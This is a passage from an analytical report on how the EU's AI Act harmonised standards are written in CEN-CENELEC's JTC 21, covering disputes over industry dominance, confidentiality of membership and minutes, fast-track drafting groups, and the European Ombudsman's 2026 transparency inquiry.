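That argument is harder to apply to harmonised standards, because companies have a strong reason to buy them and their sales may bring in a much larger share of the income. In the Public.Resource.Org case, the Commission argued that the European system could not function without paid access. According to Gornet, ISO alone receives more than €45 million a year from membership fees and sales.

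Critics can reply that the standards bodies don't pay the experts who write the standards, so buyers are not paying for the drafting. But someone has to run the committees, and without income from sales, the money would have to come from membership fees or taxpayers. Raising fees to make standards cheaper to read would make it more expensive to help write them, and would make the exemptions for academics and small firms harder to keep. Free access would therefore work best with public funding, although some standards bodies might worry about their independence if governments paid for most of their work.

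In the *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030*, the French committee acknowledges that the present model depends partly on sales and calls a change in the coming years "inéluctable" (unavoidable). It wants everyone involved to work out the new model together, but does not say who should pay.

The EU is also revising the 2012 regulation on standardisation. The European Commission (2025) promised a faster and more inclusive process, especially for small firms and start-ups. At a hearing reported in EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), a Commission official presented the revision as a core part of the EU's competitiveness plans. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, reports in *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* that the Commission aimed to publish its proposal around the end of September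 2026, within a broader "European Product Act".

ANEC, the consumer organisation, supports a limited revision. It says in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* that faster procedures must not make standard-setting less inclusive or less transparent. The experts Gornet interviewed who fit standards work around another job would probably agree, since they already struggle to keep up.

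## The dispute over industry's weight and closed meetings

Large companies can afford standards work more easily than small firms, universities or campaign groups, so one would expect many of their employees to sit on JTC 21. It is hard to find out how many do, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership. Corporate Europe Observatory, a non-profit that investigates lobbying in the EU, made its own count and later complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission was letting private bodies write rules with legal effect without enough openness or balance.

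### A count from LinkedIn

Corporate Europe Observatory published the count in *Bias baked in* in January 2025. The group searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom others had named in posts as participants. It found a few more through sources such as conference biographies, bringing the list to 143 people.

| Group | People | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
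| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company employees worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the list. Nearly a quarter worked for American firms: four for Microsoft, four for IBM, two for Amazon and at least one for Google, with others from Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm. The Chinese company Huawei had four. Euronews (2025) reported at least three people from Google, but that figure includes two who had recently left.

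A quarter of 54 is about 13, so the American companies had roughly as many people on the list as civil society. The count supports the claim that business as a whole had a majority, but it isn't enough to show that a few American companies dominate JTC 21.

### Why the figures disagree

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200 and acknowledged that most participants still came from industry, though it had no official breakdown.

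A year later the European Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

The membership may have changed in the meantime, but the methods could also explain the difference. Corporate Europe Observatory's list leaves out more than 50 of the registered experts and depends heavily on who mentions the committee online. It may overrepresent consultants who sell advice on the AI Act, since they have more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work, though the group saw no reason to think that its method favoured one kind of member. The questionnaire results could be skewed in the opposite direction if people who care about inclusiveness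 were more likely to answer. The Commission gave no response rate, and the results are on an online platform that only members and some officials can open.

The same 143 people could also be counted as mostly industry or mostly independent, depending largely on how one classifies consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with industry because consultants don't have to disclose their clients. A self-employed consultant might well choose "independent" on a questionnaire. If all 24 consultants on the list had done so, companies would be left with 38%. Consultants, academics and civil society would have 60 people, and would need only 12 of the remaining 29 for a majority. This is an extreme case, because some of the consultants work for Deloitte and Ernst & Young and would hardly call themselves independent.

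Business probably had a majority on the committee in early 2025, since the Commission and its critic agreed on this at the time. People outside the committee can't say much more than that.

The French figures are easier to check because AFNOR is one of the few national bodies that publish the membership of their AI committee. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the committee's members came from industry, including several each from Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM. Academics and researchers made up 18% and civil society 4%. Gornet had described the French delegation as varied, but she was looking at a working group on societal aspects, where one would expect to find more ethicists. The balance is similar elsewhere. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and in the British committee, two of 89 came from civil society.

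### What a headcount misses

Most members write very little, according to Gornet's interviews. An official on a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people on the committee followed the work and at most five wrote standards. A company with two full-time experts can therefore have more influence on a standard than ten organisations that only read the emails.

A multinational can also join through several national bodies. The Lyon company joins through AFNOR, whereas Google can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert, who asked not to be named, watched people from seven countries make very similar points and later realised that "they all have the same line manager". This can look like agreement across Europe, because participants in a meeting give their name and country but not their employer or client. Camille Dornier,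 who followed JTC 21 for the consumer federation BEUC, also saw colleagues from one company defend each other's comments while representing different countries.

Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national body, but can choose how hard to press it. Microsoft also hosted a plenary meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the national standards body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin. Hosting is weak evidence of control, since it may earn some goodwill but doesn't change votes or the text of a standard.

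Supplying the first draft gives a firm more influence. Working groups often begin with an open call for contributions, and a firm that already has an internal policy can offer it as a starting point. The same can happen through ISO and IEC. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the international standards JTC 21 was drawing on, and six of those editors worked for companies.

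One of these standards, ISO/IEC 42001, led to a dispute. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also JTC 21's editor for it. An expert active in both committees described "a big push" from large American technology companies to use it for the AI Act. The companies did not succeed, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed work on quality management for more than a year.

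Some of the group's interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed such delays because they would rather settle standards at the international level. At JTC 21's plenary in November 2025, the Commission's representatives attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The two explanations could both be true, but the Commission's does not require anyone to have acted in bad faith.

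Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed just over ten people, several of them anonymously. Their accounts show how a company can gain more influence than its number of representatives would suggest, but not how often this changes the text of a standard.

### Faster drafting in smaller groups

In the autumn of 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed who would write the delayed standards. On 30 September their Technical Board, which oversees the programme, postponed any new AI project that the Commission had not requested. Two weeks later, alongside the exception on the formal vote, it asked for small drafting groups to finish six of the most delayed drafts. These drafting groups were to consist of "already active experts", and the working groups would receive the texts afterwards for information and final comments.

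Some experts in the working groups objected, according to ETUC. To apply the measures, the chair of JTC 21 then drew up a plan meant to take the experts' concerns into account.

On paper, the measures narrow participation. The people already active were those who could pay for the hours themselves or whose employers could, so a group chosen from them will tend to reproduce the existing imbalance. An association of job seekers that joined in October 2025 would have had little chance of drafting anything. Skipping the formal vote also makes comments from the public enquiry count for less, because they can wait for the next version, and those comments are the only say that people outside the committees have.

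The measures also have a fair case in their favour. A handful of people were already doing most of the writing, so the small groups may only have made this official. The standards were badly late, and companies were waiting for them. The recognised stakeholder organisations, which represent small firms (SBS), consumers (ANEC), the environment (ECOS) and workers (ETUC), have no vote on the standards, so they lose nothing directly when CEN and CENELEC skip a vote. They would lose more if the working groups had too little time to discuss the text.

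About 200 people from 22 European countries still registered for the November plenary in Copenhagen. ANEC, ETUC and SBS attended, as did Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights. But the drafting happens in small groups, and CEN and CENELEC do not publish their members' names. EN 18286 is a poor test of the measures because it went through a formal vote after all.

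At the same meeting, the task group on inclusiveness presented the results of its questionnaire and proposed ways to widen participation. Meanwhile, AFNOR was using EU money to prepare training for current and future members of JTC 21, and it asked people what they had found difficult about standards work. The training might help the Lyon company's engineer follow a meeting, but it would come too late for some of the six drafts.

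### What the rules keep confidential

The internal regulations of CEN and CENELEC keep outsiders from following the discussion. Under these rules, working documents should not circulate outside the bodies that cooperate in the work. The restriction covers agendas, minutes, and drafts until the public enquiry.

The second rule is in the code of conduct for experts. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as a promise to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants", but the full sentence applies only when someone uses information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes and does not have consent to name the source. Read that way, the rule protects people who speak frankly without making the whole membership secret. But participants seem to understand it more broadly. An expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that the confidentiality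 rules prohibited even discussing who was on the committee.

The membership list gives each expert's name and the national body that appointed them, but not their employer. Someone listed as a French expert could work for a university, a start-up or Microsoft. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission replied that it held no document showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. The answer on affiliations is plausible, but the one on minutes is less convincing because several Commission officials can access the online platform where the committee stores them. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask for a review of the refusal.

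The Commission also argued that it would have to refuse such documents even if it held them. It said the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on access to harmonised standards concerned standards already cited in the Official Journal, which have legal effects, while drafts and minutes do not. Publishing them, it argued, could also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission also pointed out that outsiders can comment during the public enquiry, or register with their national body and read the documents as members. Getting access through a national body can be slow, and the expert from the non-profit organisation had waited nine months for it.

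CEN and CENELEC answered that they had done more to inform the public about AI than they usually do. They cited JTC 21's website, its LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, had also published a table of the committee's projects in 2024, a step he called highly unusual. Outsiders, such as a rejected job applicant, can learn from these sources which standards are coming and when, but not who argued for a weaker clause on bias or why the committee accepted it.

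Discussing an unfinished text in private is reasonable, because an engineer may be more willing to propose a compromise if competitors cannot quote it the next day. This is a reason to keep some minutes closed, but a much weaker reason to hide who employs the participants. AFNOR's own AI committee still functions even though AFNOR publishes who sits on it.

### The Commission's defence

The Commission's main argument for industry's role is that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who understand AI systems, many of whom work in industry. Companies will also be the main users of the standards, and a committee without them might write tests that nobody could carry out.

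Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules similar to those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on policy and legislation. The Commission replied that members of these groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The same requirement in JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems, including the one in Lyon.

That is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but it doesn't answer most of the complaint. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, publish minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. A company can declare its interest and still take part. On disclosure, the Commission said only that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would have to be assessed. Giving away drafts could reduce sales of standards, but publishing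 a list of the experts' employers seems much less likely to do so.

The Commission also pointed to the posts that the recognised stakeholder organisations hold:

- SBS leads the working group on operational aspects, which is writing the risk management standard.
- ETUC chairs the task group on inclusiveness, with ANEC as co-chair.
- ANEC has experts in every working group.
- ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance.

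SBS's post is the most important of these, because the leader of a working group judges when the group has reached consensus. It is good evidence against the idea that large technology companies run everything. But SBS represents small businesses, which also have to pay for compliance and may want light requirements. A different working group, on engineering, is handling the bias draft. ETUC and ANEC clearly represent people affected by AI systems, but the task group they lead deals with participation, not the text of the standards.

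### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory filed its complaint on 16 July 2025, and Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked for documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations. She observed that the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

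Anjinho also questioned the Commission's statement, in its answers of January 2025, that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it. She found this difficult to reconcile with recent case law, which requires the Commission to monitor their work in detail. In its reply of February 2026, the Commission complained that the quotation was incomplete, because it had also mentioned its power to review and reject standards. But it accepted that it had to monitor the drafting, a clearer position than it had taken a year earlier.

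By the spring the inquiry had narrowed to transparency. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, wrote that the Commission had clarified several aspects of its monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness. She still wanted to know whether it had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. She also saw a gap in the Commission's legal argument, because the Court of Justice had found a public interest in disclosing finished standards but had not decided whether this extended to minutes and lists of participants. The ruling therefore helps Corporate Europe Observatory less than it had hoped, without settling the matter in the Commission's favour.

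Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the official summary, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, gave standards a meaningful review before approving them, and was working to increase the participation of civil society. Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. The European Ombudsman's news release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), put this point in its headline.

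The Commission can fairly claim that the Ombudsman sided with it on its own conduct. Corporate Europe Observatory can claim that she shared its concern about closed procedures, although her suggestions are not binding. The summary of her decision contains no finding on what share of JTC 21's members work for industry, so the decision does not settle the dispute over those figures. She could also act on CEN and CENELEC only through the Commission.

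The Commission has some means to act on the suggestions. Its standardisation request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report on how they have enabled different interests to take part. The Commission could ask them to include figures on participants by type of employer, then publish those figures without naming anyone.

A change in the law could go further. Adach (2026) reported in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for the think tank OpenForum Europe, that by 7 October 2026 the Commission had published its proposal to replace the 2012 regulation. Parliament and the member states could add to it a duty to publish experts' employers and consultants' clients. But they would first have to agree on the whole regulation, and JTC 21 may well have finished the bias standard by then.
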